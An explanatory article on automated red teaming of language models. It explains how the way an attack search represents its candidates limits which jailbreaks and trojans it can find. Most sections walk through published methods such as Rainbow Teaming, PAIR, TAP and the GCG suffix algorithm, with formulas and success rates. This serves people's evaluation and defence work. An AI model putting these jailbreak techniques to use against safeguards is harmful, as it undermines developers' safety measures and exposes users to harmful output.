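# How the Representation Used by an Attack Search Limits Which Vulnerabilities It Can Find in a Language Model

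## What an attack search is and how it can miss a failure

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, usually on behalf of its developer, to find dangerous behaviour before anyone else does. Software now does much of this work for language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots and similar products. In an attack search, one program proposes an input, the model responds, and another program scores the response. The search repeats this cycle and keeps the best attacks.

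The representation of an attack search is the kind of object it varies. A template search combines predefined meaningful parts, such as a persona, a framing and a topic. In a free-form search, a language model writes and revises whole prompts. A token-gradient search swaps small pieces of text, which it chooses using calculations on the target model's internals. An activation-space search leaves the text unchanged and looks for changes to the numbers inside the model that cause a failure. The representation determines which failures a search can find, and it makes some of those very unlikely to turn up. An activation-space search can also produce failures that no user could trigger by typing.

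### From text to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The first step replaces each token with its position in that list. In course slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2024), the phrase "thanks for all the" becomes the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number then selects a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding.

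*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every token position, mixing in information from earlier positions. These intermediate vectors are called activations. From the last layer's output, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can select the most likely token every time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another.

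The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 32 layers, and represents each token with 4,096 numbers in each layer. The newer model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has more tokens (196,608) and more layers (48), but also uses 4,096 numbers per token in each layer.

### Failures, judges and success rates

Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a response that declines is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase that someone added to the training data.

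Each response has to be judged as a failure or not. Because there can be thousands of responses, the judge is rarely a person and is usually a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with grading instructions. The attack success rate is the share of attempts or test requests for which the judge classifies the attack as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because published rates mostly count the harmful requests that at least one attack got answered, and studies differ in how many tries each request receives.

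### The five parts of a search

*Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, treats automated red teaming as a search problem and splits it into a state space, a search goal and a search operation. The survey compares the search to a program that walks through a graph looking for a node with some property. Of the 20 published methods it sorts this way, 16 vary prompts and four vary suffixes, which are strings that the search adds to the end of a request.

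One of the 16 is an attack on embeddings. Classifying it under prompts hides the fact that its candidates are vectors and that the result need not correspond to any text. Two additions to the survey's scheme make this clear: the map from a candidate to what the model receives, and the budget. An attack search then has five parts.

- The candidates, a set *C*: filled-in templates, texts, token strings or changes to activations.
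- The map *g*, which turns a candidate *c* into what the model receives, *g*(*c*).
- The moves that lead from one candidate to the next.
- The score, which ranks candidates.
- The budget, usually a number of queries to the model.

The reachable set is the image of the map, *g*(*C*), which contains everything the search could in principle present to the model. It depends only on *C* and *g*. The moves, the score and the budget determine which portion of the set a particular run visits.

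In practice, testers can change these parts separately. *Value Probes* (2026) describes red teaming over whole conversations, where a candidate is the conversation so far and a move is the next user message. Its software lets testers change how a branch's promise is estimated while keeping the same search strategy. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows the map most clearly. A candidate there is a short list of random numbers. A fixed formula turns the list into one vector for each slot in the prompt, replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding of a second model, the surrogate, and decodes the tokens into text. Each token string that can occur corresponds to a region in the space of random numbers, so the search can never produce a string that has no region, however long it runs. Eshra and colleagues note that different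 surrogates "expose different regions of prompt space", so swapping the surrogate changes which prompts the search can present, even though the candidates keep the same form.

The number of responses sampled per request can change a reported success rate as much as the attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a token-gradient search on the same model. The 89% came from generating 392 responses per request and counting the most promising one, while the 31% came from a single response. If a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, the probability of getting at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on a supposedly safe model by sending each unmodified request 50 times with the randomness turned up.

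### How large the reachable sets are

A template search with 10 personas, 12 framings, 8 languages and 50 topics has 10 × 12 × 8 × 50 = 48,000 prompts. A tester who sends one prompt a second finishes them all in about 13 hours.

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000^20 strings of 20 tokens, or about 10^102. Trying them all at a billion strings a second would take more than 10^85 years. With the Solar Open 2 vocabulary, the number of strings rises to about 10^106.

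Activations are continuous, so mathematically they can change in infinitely many ways, but computers round them to a finite set of values. If a computer stores each number in 16 bits, the 4,096 numbers for one token at one layer have 2^65,536 possible bit patterns, or about 10^19,728.

The larger sets do not contain the smaller ones. For example, a search that adds 20 tokens to the end of a fixed request can present 10^102 inputs, but none of them is a 100-token prompt that sets up a persona before the request. A large set also helps little if the search tries only a few thousand of its inputs. The template search is the only one of the three that can finish, so only it can show that none of its prompts, 48,000 in this case, produced a response that the judge flagged.

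### Three ways to miss, and one false find

Let *F* be the set of inputs that trigger a given failure. A structural miss occurs when the reachable set contains no inputs from *F*, in which case the search can't find the failure however large its budget is.

If they do overlap, the search can still fail to land in the overlap. This is a search miss. For blind sampling, Eshra and colleagues give the average number of hits from *N* independent samples as *N* × *p*, where *p* is the probability that one sample triggers the failure. If *p* is one in 100,000, a test with 1,000 prompts would average 0.01 hits and find nothing 99% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. If users' prompts had the same *p*, a billion of them would produce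 about 10,000 failures. Jones and colleagues also give each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a response sampled from it shows the behaviour, and they found that this probability is small but not zero for many prompts. A search can therefore send a prompt that is able to trigger the failure, get a refusal and move on.

Most attack searches do better than blind sampling because their moves and scores concentrate the budget where earlier candidates did well. Eshra and colleagues search in stages, each time keeping the candidates with the most severe responses and exploring around them. If each stage keeps a tenth of the candidates, five stages are enough to reach responses as rare as one in 100,000. They studied overlong and repetitive responses, and in some cases needed only 200 evaluations. Those behaviours come in degrees, so the method can progress through increasingly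 severe responses. When a failure is either fully present or fully absent, the search has no partial failures to guide it and can expect to find only roughly *N* × *p* failures, as in blind sampling.

An attack search can reach a failure and still miss it if the judge labels the harmful response harmless. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the responses that people had labeled harmful, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was a false positive. Three small general models with grading instructions caught 6%, 17% and 65%. If a search hits the same failure three times and the judge's errors are independent, the 65% judge misses all three hits about 4% of the time, and the 17% judge does so 56% of the time. Responses to one failure tend to resemble each other, so the real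 odds of missing all three are probably higher. Gao did not tune the grading instructions, and larger judges may do much better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested the same dedicated classifier and five published grading procedures, all run on one stronger model. The best procedure, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and grades each, agreed with human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses.

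Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Mu describes one judge that counts incomplete or fictionalised help as a successful attack, and another that scores an answer by how specific and convincing it is. A vague answer within a story could pass the first judge and score poorly on the second.

Judges also raise false alarms. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and they confirmed only 1,437 as harmful, about 22% (the paper swaps its two percentages). Nobody labelled the responses that the judge had passed, so this figure doesn't measure how many failures it missed. Both kinds of error affect the measured success rate. If *α* is the true rate, *t* the share of real failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless responses that it flags, the expected measured rate is *tα* + *f*(1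 − *α*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, only because the judge makes a different mix of misses and false alarms on each system.

Judge errors do more damage when the judge also supplies the score that guides the search, because an early error can steer the search away from a promising region and cause it to miss a failure there. Lin and colleagues note that biases in a classifier's training data narrow what a search explores.

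The opposite mistake is to find an unrealizable failure, one that users cannot trigger because it comes from changing embeddings or activations in a way that no real input would. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, but activations range over a continuous space, so almost all of that space corresponds to no prompt. The paper proves, under assumptions about how the model's parameters arise, that steered activations almost surely do not exactly match those of any prompt. The theorem leaves open whether some prompt comes close enough to produce the same behaviour, so finding a failure by steering does not show whether a prompt could also cause it.

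### An invented model with four failures

Imagine a model that refuses harmful requests reliably, with four exceptions:

- The persona failure: it answers questions about forged documents when told to speak as a ship's captain.
- The rewording failure: it answers a forbidden request phrased as a disappointed customer's letter of complaint.
- The string failure: a trojan makes it comply whenever one particular nonsense string of 20 tokens follows the request.
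- The activation failure: it complies when someone adds a certain vector to its activations at layer 15, and no prompt has a similar effect.

The table shows what each search could express, regardless of luck or budget. The token-gradient search here adds 20 tokens to a fixed request.

| Failure | Template search | Free-form search | Token-gradient search | Activation-space search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
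| Persona | Yes, if the lists include captain and forgery | Yes | Only if the request concerns forgery and 20 tokens can set up the persona | The behaviour, without the prompt |
| Rewording | Only if someone wrote that framing | Yes | No, the original wording stays in place | The behaviour, without the prompt |
| String | No | In principle | Yes | The behaviour, without the trigger |
| Activation | No | No | No | Yes |

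If the template lists do include the captain and forgery, and the failure appears in every framing and language, then 12 × 8 = 96 of the 48,000 prompts trigger it, or one in 500. A complete run finds all of them. A tester limited to 500 random draws has a 37% chance of finding none, which would be a search miss. If the list of personas leaves out the captain, the same failure becomes a structural miss. A complete run then finds no prompts that trigger it, and the report looks the same as one for a model without the failure.

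The free-form search can write the letter of complaint, but its chance of doing so depends on how often the attacking model produces such letters. If the rate is one in 100,000 prompts, a run of 1,000 independent prompts has about a 1% chance of including one. An attacking model that samples from its full vocabulary could also produce the nonsense string, since it gives every token some probability, but this is far too unlikely to expect in practice. The token-gradient search is built for such strings, but if 19 correct tokens out of 20 have no more effect than none, its calculations may not show which changes lead toward the trigger.

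Only the activation-space search finds the fourth failure, and how much this should worry the developer depends on who can access the model's internals. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can add the vector, but people who can only send the model text can't trigger the failure.

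## How template search and free-form search work

Template search and free-form search both send readable text to the target, the model under test. In template search, people write the parts of a template in advance, while in free-form search another language model, the attacker, writes the whole prompt.

### Slots and grammars

A template is a text with gaps, called slots, each with a list of values that can fill it. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists six templates for testing AI agents against planted instructions. Each has a slot for the action the attacker wants the agent to take, and one also has slots for the user's name and the model's name. The test environment supplies the names, so 50 actions give 6 × 50 = 300 prompts.

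A grammar is more flexible, because its rules let one part contain another. Suppose a rule lets a framing wrap either a plain request or one that is already framed. With 12 framings and up to three layers, there are 12 + 144 + 1,728 = 1,884 ways to frame each request. Without a limit on layers, there are infinitely many ways, but they all use the same 12 framings. Lin and colleagues describe a related method, JADE, which parses a request and changes its grammatical structure to make the sentence more complex.

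A template search can't find failures that depend on a value nobody listed or a dimension nobody thought of. For example, a search with slots for persona, framing, language and topic sends single messages, so it can't find a failure that takes five turns of conversation to set up. Broad categories can hide such gaps. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that coarse lists of harms can leave out infrequent edge cases. If the value "fraud" stands for three sample requests, a report can list fraud as tested even though the search never tried an unusual kind of fraud.

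### Rainbow Teaming: a fixed grid filled with free text

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, combined fixed categories with text that a language model writes. Their method adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution it has found for each combination of features. In the main experiment the features are 10 risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and 10 attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. The archive is therefore a grid of 100 cells, with room for one prompt in each. After filling it with starting prompts, the search repeats five steps:

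1. The program draws a prompt from the archive at random and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, and then rewrites it again to fit the attack style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the old one. This removes about 24% of them.
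4. The target responds to the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares this response with the response to the prompt already in the cell. If it finds the new response more unsafe, the new prompt takes the cell.

The judge compares pairs of responses because a fixed scale has a maximum score, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher. The judge votes several times on each pair, with the order of the responses swapped, because judge models can favour whichever response comes first.

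After the search had run for 2,000 iterations against Llama 2-chat 7B, a separate judge counted about 92% of the prompts in the archive as successful. The search did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues let it rewrite prompts only within a cell, and when they made it write every prompt from scratch. Prompts that work for one kind of harm apparently make good starting points for another.

The grid restricts the search's targets more than the text the mutator can write. The mutator could write a role-play prompt featuring a ship's captain without anyone having listed captains. But the program never targets an eleventh attack style, and Samvelyan and colleagues name the "pre-defined and fixed" categories as a limitation. If the mutator produces a new style anyway, the archive stores it under one of the ten existing names, because the program assigns the label before the mutator writes the text.

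The archive can also lose failures that the search has already found. If two unrelated role-play prompts both get help with fraud, they belong in the same cell, and the archive keeps only one. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest storing several prompts per cell. According to *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor called Ruby Teaming gives the archive a memory of earlier prompts, and another, Ferret, adds a score for ranking them. One failure can also fill many cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter in step 3, the success rate rose to 99%, but the search reused effective prompts across the grid.

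### h4rm3l: composing attack steps

Another way to extend a template search is to let it chain operations. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *h4rm3l*, designed a small programming language for this. Each step takes a text and returns a changed text, for instance by translating it, encoding it, rewriting it in a persuasive tone or adding a persona. An attack is a program *p* that applies one or more steps to any request *x*. Its score is its attack success rate:

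ASR(*p*) = average over requests *x* of *H*(*x*, LM(*p*(*x*)))

Here LM(*p*(*x*)) is the target's response to the transformed request, and *H* is 1 if the judge calls that response harmful and 0 otherwise.

If the library has 20 steps, a template with one slot for a step can produce 20 attacks per request. Chains of up to three steps give 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 attacks, and chains of up to five give about 3.4 million. Many steps also have settings, which multiply these numbers.

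The language also has a generic step that runs any Python function on the text. Doumbouya and colleagues point out that this makes every transformation of a string expressible. A function can discard the request and return a fixed text, so the reachable set includes every possible prompt, including nonsense strings. This eliminates structural misses for single-prompt attacks.

A search can miss attacks that its programs are able to express. In each round, a language model reads 15 example programs and writes 20 new ones. The search tries each new program on five requests and adds those that score above average to the pool of examples. The most efficient version favours successful examples, and favours them more strongly in later rounds. Against GPT-4o, its 20 best programs averaged more than 80% success by the tenth round. Doumbouya and colleagues then restricted the programs to two generic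 steps, one for custom code and one for a custom prefix or suffix, and the average stayed below 70% even after 80 rounds. In principle the two generic steps can express the same attacks, so the lower success rate comes from the search failing to find them. The specialised steps help because they make good attacks short and easy for the language model to write.

This comparison used one target and a judge that agreed with people on 78% of responses. Testing on five requests also makes the scores noisy. A program that works on 20% of requests has a 0.8^5 = 33% chance of failing on all five.

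The search did find some values that nobody had listed. It produced programs using Morse code and Pig Latin, neither of which appeared in the starting examples. Doumbouya and colleagues think other encodings in those examples probably led to them, so the starting examples still influence which programs the search produces.

### The first free-form attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced the use of one language model to attack another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was also Gopher. They gave the attacker the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. The attacker wrote half a million questions, and a classifier labelled the chatbot's replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) as offensive.

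Perez and colleagues then used these successes to find more. They put some into the attacker's prompt as examples, and separately trained the attacker to imitate them. Starting from the imitating attacker, they also applied reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the classifier's probability that reply *y* to question *x* is offensive, the reward is

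*R* = −log(1 − *r*(*x*, *y*))

This is about 0.01 when the classifier's probability is 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. An output without a question mark gets −3 instead.

On this reward alone, the attacker could end up repeating its single best question. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how far the attacker's token probabilities have moved from where they started. Training minimises

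*α* × KL + (1 − *α*) × *L*

where *L* is the reinforcement-learning loss, which pushes toward higher reward, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. With *α* = 0.3, the weakest setting they tried, more than 40% of the questions got offensive replies, though by then most of them followed one pattern.

The penalty also keeps the attacker's output close to ordinary language. Perez and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for failures that users might encounter, and they contrasted their questions with the nonsense strings that gradient-based searches produce. The penalty makes such strings even less likely to turn up than with an untrained attacker.

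### Proposing, scoring and revising

A person who gets a refusal usually rewords the request. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) automated this with PAIR, introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The attacker receives a harmful request and writes a prompt to get it answered. The target responds, and a judge scores whether the attack worked. If it failed, the attacker uses the prompt, response and score to write a new prompt. The attacker keeps the whole history, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

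Chao and colleagues usually ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel, with at most three prompts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. This favours breadth, since each exchange allows only two revisions. Free-form search also has some template-like guidance here, because the attacker's instructions come in three versions, based on logical appeal, authority and role play, with examples of each. The attacker can still use other strategies, but the instructions make some prompts much more likely than others.

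*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) introduced TAP, which turns PAIR's chain of revisions into a tree. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of every remaining prompt. An evaluator model removes those it rates unlikely to work, and the target answers the rest. If none succeeds, the highest-scoring prompts go into the next round. PAIR corresponds to a single path through this tree, with no prompts removed.

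Most of the improvement in success came from the branching. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, compared with 48% when the attacker wrote only one variation at a time. Without the removal steps, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. Removing prompts before the target has answered them saves queries but risks a search miss, because the evaluator may wrongly predict that a strange prompt will fail.

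### Attackers in 2026

Two methods from 2026 use a free-form attacker in nearly opposite ways. One trains the attacker on repeated attempts at the same request, while the other starts by having it write thousands of prompts without revising any.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a paper from Microsoft, trained attackers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same request. A judge model gives each attempt a reward *A* between 0 and 1 for how fully the target's response meets the harmful goal. It gives another, *P*, for whether the prompt is coherent, stays on the request and follows the assigned strategy. Attackers that write out their reasoning get a third reward for that. The program converts each reward *r* into

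*z* = (*r* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that reward across the group, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. It adds the *z* values with chosen weights, rescales the totals across all requests in the batch, and trains the attacker to make attempts with high totals more likely. As in the 2022 work, a KL penalty holds the attacker near its starting point.

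Suppose four attempts at a request get *A* rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the successful attempt gets *z* = 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four get 0, every *z* is 0, and *A* provides no direction for improvement on that request. If the attacker sometimes triggers a failure, training can therefore make it do so much more often, but training gets little help in finding a failure that no attempt has come near. When every *A* reward is 0, *P* still provides a signal, but only about the prompt's quality. A nonsense string that worked would get a high *A* and a low *P*.

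Conversations can run for several turns, and the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. Each turn gets its own reward, so the attacker can learn which message led to success. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that models whose refusals had been trained away were not necessarily good attackers, and that GRPO tends to reduce the variety of attacks over time.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, uses an attacker that writes between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts in one step. The attacker receives the description of a safety policy but no suggested strategies. A smaller model stands in for the target and answers each prompt five times, and the search keeps only the prompts for which all five answers are harmful. Most of these also work on the intended target, but the search misses any failure that the target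 has and the stand-in lacks.

A prompt that gets a harmful answer 80% of the time passes the five-out-of-five rule with probability 0.8^5 = 33%, and one that does so half the time passes with probability 3%. The rule makes sense for collecting reliable attacks, but it discards most prompts that cause harm only occasionally, and those matter for a model that receives billions of queries a day.

To broaden the results, Hu and colleagues can show the attacker an earlier success and tell it to choose another topic. They can also make the prompts resemble those of real users. For each token, the program mixes the attacker's probabilities with those of a second model trained on real users' prompts:

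(1 − *α*) × *p*_attack + *α* × *p*_user

A larger *α* gives more realistic prompts but fewer successful attacks. Another version of the method removes near-duplicate prompts so that the most common strategies don't dominate, then trains the attacker to prefer its best-scoring prompts over randomly chosen others.

### How sampling limits a free-form attacker

An attacker that gives every token some probability can in principle write any string that fits its length limit. Most of its misses are therefore search misses, and their size follows from how language models generate text. As Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

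*P*(*x*₁ … *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁ … *x*ₙ₋₁)

The invented model's trojan needs one particular nonsense string of 20 tokens. If the attacker gives each of these tokens a probability of 10^-5, roughly the chance of drawing it at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, the whole string has probability (10^-5)^20 = 10^-100.

Any particular sensible sentence is improbable too. If each of its 20 tokens has a probability of 0.3, the sentence has a probability of about 3.5 × 10^-11. But a failure that depends on meaning usually has many possible wordings. If a million wordings trigger it and each is about this likely, their combined probability is 3.5 × 10^-5, or one prompt in 29,000. A batch of 10,000 independent prompts would have a 29% chance of including one. The invented model's letter of complaint is a failure of this type, while only one string triggers the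 trojan.

In practice, most attacker models sample from only part of their vocabulary. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from all of it tends to produce incoherent text, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up to a noticeable share of the probability. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value *p*. It sets the probability of every other token to exactly zero and scales up the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. Top-*k* sampling does the same but keeps the *k* most likely tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) describes such truncation as ubiquitous in language generation. Perez and colleagues used nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95, and Chao and colleagues used *p* = 0.9.

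Nucleus sampling usually keeps between one and a thousand tokens, so it will almost always exclude a token with a probability of 10^-5. Excluding just one token in the trojan's string reduces the string's probability from 10^-100 to 0. This turns the search miss into a structural miss, although no tester could notice the difference.

The difference can be noticeable for less extreme failures. Suppose a failure occurs whenever a prompt contains a certain dialect word, and the attacker would use that word in one prompt out of 10,000. With full sampling, about ten of 100,000 prompts would contain the word. If the word always falls outside the kept set, no prompt will contain it, however many are sampled. Truncation also makes common wordings more likely. With *p* = 0.9, each kept token's probability rises by up to 11%, so a 20-token phrase can become up to about eight times as likely.

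The set of tokens that truncation keeps depends on the text so far, so a word excluded in one conversation can become likely enough to keep once the instructions or the target's reply mention it. In PAIR, for example, the target's replies become part of the text that the attacker continues. The miss is structural only if at least one token the failure needs falls outside the kept set in every context that the search can create. Testers can also turn truncation off, but more of the prompts will then be incoherent.

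### What each search offers in return

A template search can try all of its prompts, so its coverage is countable. Its results are also easy to interpret. If one persona fails with every framing and no other persona does, the persona is the likely cause. A free-form search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Perez and colleagues treat it as evidence of low risk only on the kind of inputs the attacker tends to write.

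For free-form searches, Hu and colleagues count how many of 112 combinations of 14 safety policies and 8 languages are covered. A combination is covered if more than 1,000 of 10,000 generated prompts succeed and differ enough in wording. But this count rises both when the search improves and when the target is less safe, so a low count does not show how much of the space the search explored.

Free-form search can adapt to its target. PAIR's attacker can respond to the refusal it has just received, while a fixed list of templates is the same for every target. The h4rm3l results suggest that adapting is valuable, since the best programs against one model were rarely as effective against others. Testers can also start with templates and adapt them, as in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, where the six fixed templates also serve as starting points for a language model to refine.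 The search can then move beyond the original 300 prompts, but testers can no longer say what fraction of the possible prompts the search has covered.

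## How token-gradient search and activation-space search work

Template search and free-form search need only the target's responses. Token-gradient search and activation-space search also need its parameters, because both calculate gradients. A gradient lists, for each number that feeds into a result, how fast the result would rise or fall if that number changed slightly.

### Greedy coordinate gradient, step by step

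*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard token-gradient search. GCG appends a suffix, usually 20 tokens long, to the unchanged harmful request. It searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with a scripted sentence that agrees to the request and repeats its topic. A model that begins this way will probably go on to give the harmful answer.

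If *x* is the whole input and *y*₁ … *y*ₕ are the tokens of the script, the loss is

*L*(*x*) = −log *P*(*y*₁ … *y*ₕ | *x*)

The loss is 0 if the model is certain to open with the script and 4.6 if the probability is 1%. Each round of the search tries to lower it in five steps:

1. The program writes each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings picks out the token's embedding. The program can therefore calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in the list.
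2. For each position in the suffix, the gradient has one entry per vocabulary token. The program shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative entries, which are the ones that should lower the loss most.
3. It creates 512 candidates. Each one changes a random position to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all 512 candidates and calculates their true losses.
5. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts the next round from there.

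With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single swaps. The shortlists reduce these to 20 × 256 = 5,120, and the program tests about a tenth of them each round, or 256,000 strings in a typical run of 500 rounds. The string with the lowest loss in each round replaces the old suffix even if the loss is higher than before, which can help the search escape a local minimum.

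The program finds one suffix for many requests by summing the gradients and losses across them. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 requests this way, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2 7B-Chat.

### Why the gradient is only a local guide

The gradient describes tiny changes to a one-hot vector, but the search must replace the whole token. Let *t* measure how far the input has moved from the current token (*t* = 0) to a different one (*t* = 1). Only *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 are real inputs. Suppose the loss on the way to token A is 2 − *t* + 3*t*², and on the way to token B it is 2 + 0.5*t* − 2*t*². At the start, the slope is −1 for A and +0.5 for B, so the gradient favours A. But swapping to A raises the loss from 2 to 4, while swapping to B lowers it to 0.5. Step 4 would show that A is a bad choice, but it can't select B if B isn't on the shortlist.

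The gradient also scores each swap separately, so two tokens that lower the loss only as a pair may each look unpromising alone. The invented model's trojan is an extreme case, because its 20 tokens work only together.

Gradients still help the search. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tried random token swaps on Llama 3 8B instead of swaps shortlisted by gradient, and the random swaps did worst under both scoring rules they tested.

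The way a search uses gradients also affects what it finds. An older method, AutoPrompt, picks one position per round and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues ran AutoPrompt and GCG with the same number of tokens, candidates and rounds, trying to make Llama 2 7B-Chat output each of 100 exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on 3%. Both methods could give the model the same inputs, so most of AutoPrompt's failures occurred because it didn't find inputs that would have worked.

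AI agents now design better search algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from 33 published methods and repeatedly rewrote and tested the algorithm. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. With the same suffix length, loss and computing budget, the best published method fooled it on 48% of 40 test requests, and the best new method on 80%. Most of the progress came from recombining and retuning existing methods.

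Another task in *Claudini* shows how a search can miss a simple solution. The search had to make a model output ten random tokens using a 15-token prompt. One solution is to write out the ten tokens and ask the model to repeat them, but only the agent running GPT-5.5 found this strategy.

### Limits of the usual setup

GCG can change tokens at any position, but by convention it changes only a suffix, which is why it can't find the invented model's rewording failure. Most gradient-based attacks also fix the suffix length in advance, as *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) points out. The search in that paper can lengthen the suffix after failed attempts, which expands the set of prompts it can reach.

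Searches often restrict the vocabulary as well. According to Geisler and colleagues, GCG only swaps in tokens made of ASCII characters, which cover unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation. With this setting, GCG cannot find a trojan trigger written in Arabic or Chinese script.

GCG misjudges some suffixes because it scores them by how likely the model is to begin with a scripted reply. Geisler and colleagues show a suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B a better than 60% chance of opening with the script, but the model then finished its reply harmlessly. Some models under attack refused in their first sentences and then gave the harmful answer anyway. GCG can give a low rank to a suffix that causes this, because the reply doesn't start with the script.

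GCG needs gradients, so testers cannot run it directly on a model they can reach only through a text interface. They can instead run it on open models and try the resulting suffixes on the closed one. Zou and colleagues tested three 2023 models this way and got answers to 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a request as answered if any of their suffixes worked. Success on the closed models rose in the first half of a run, then began to fall as the suffix became too specialised. The open models' gradients cannot guide the search to a failure that only the closed model has.

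### Changing the objective but not the representation

The scripted reply is part of the score, or objective, so testers can replace it without changing which inputs the search can try. For example, *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) keeps GCG's token swaps and fixed-length suffix but uses a loss designed to make models reason for too long.

Geisler and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. Their version of GCG uses up to four replies in each round: the script, a random reply, the reply the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. A judge gives each reply *y*ᵢ a reward *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The search then tries to increase

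Σ (*r*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) × log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

where *m*ᵢ is the average reward of the other replies. If three replies have rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, their weights are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The search therefore favours suffixes that make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. Standard GCG is the special case in which the script is the only reply and always has a reward of 1.

The success rate on 200 requests rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B, with the suffix length, number of candidates and number of rounds unchanged. On a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers, it rose from 2% to 23%. A tester who used only the scripted reply would have concluded that 20-token suffixes almost never work on that model.

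Even without gradients, random swaps combined with the new objective's way of choosing the best candidate beat standard GCG by a wide margin. However, the same judge supplied the rewards and the final verdicts, so part of the gain could come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of replies.

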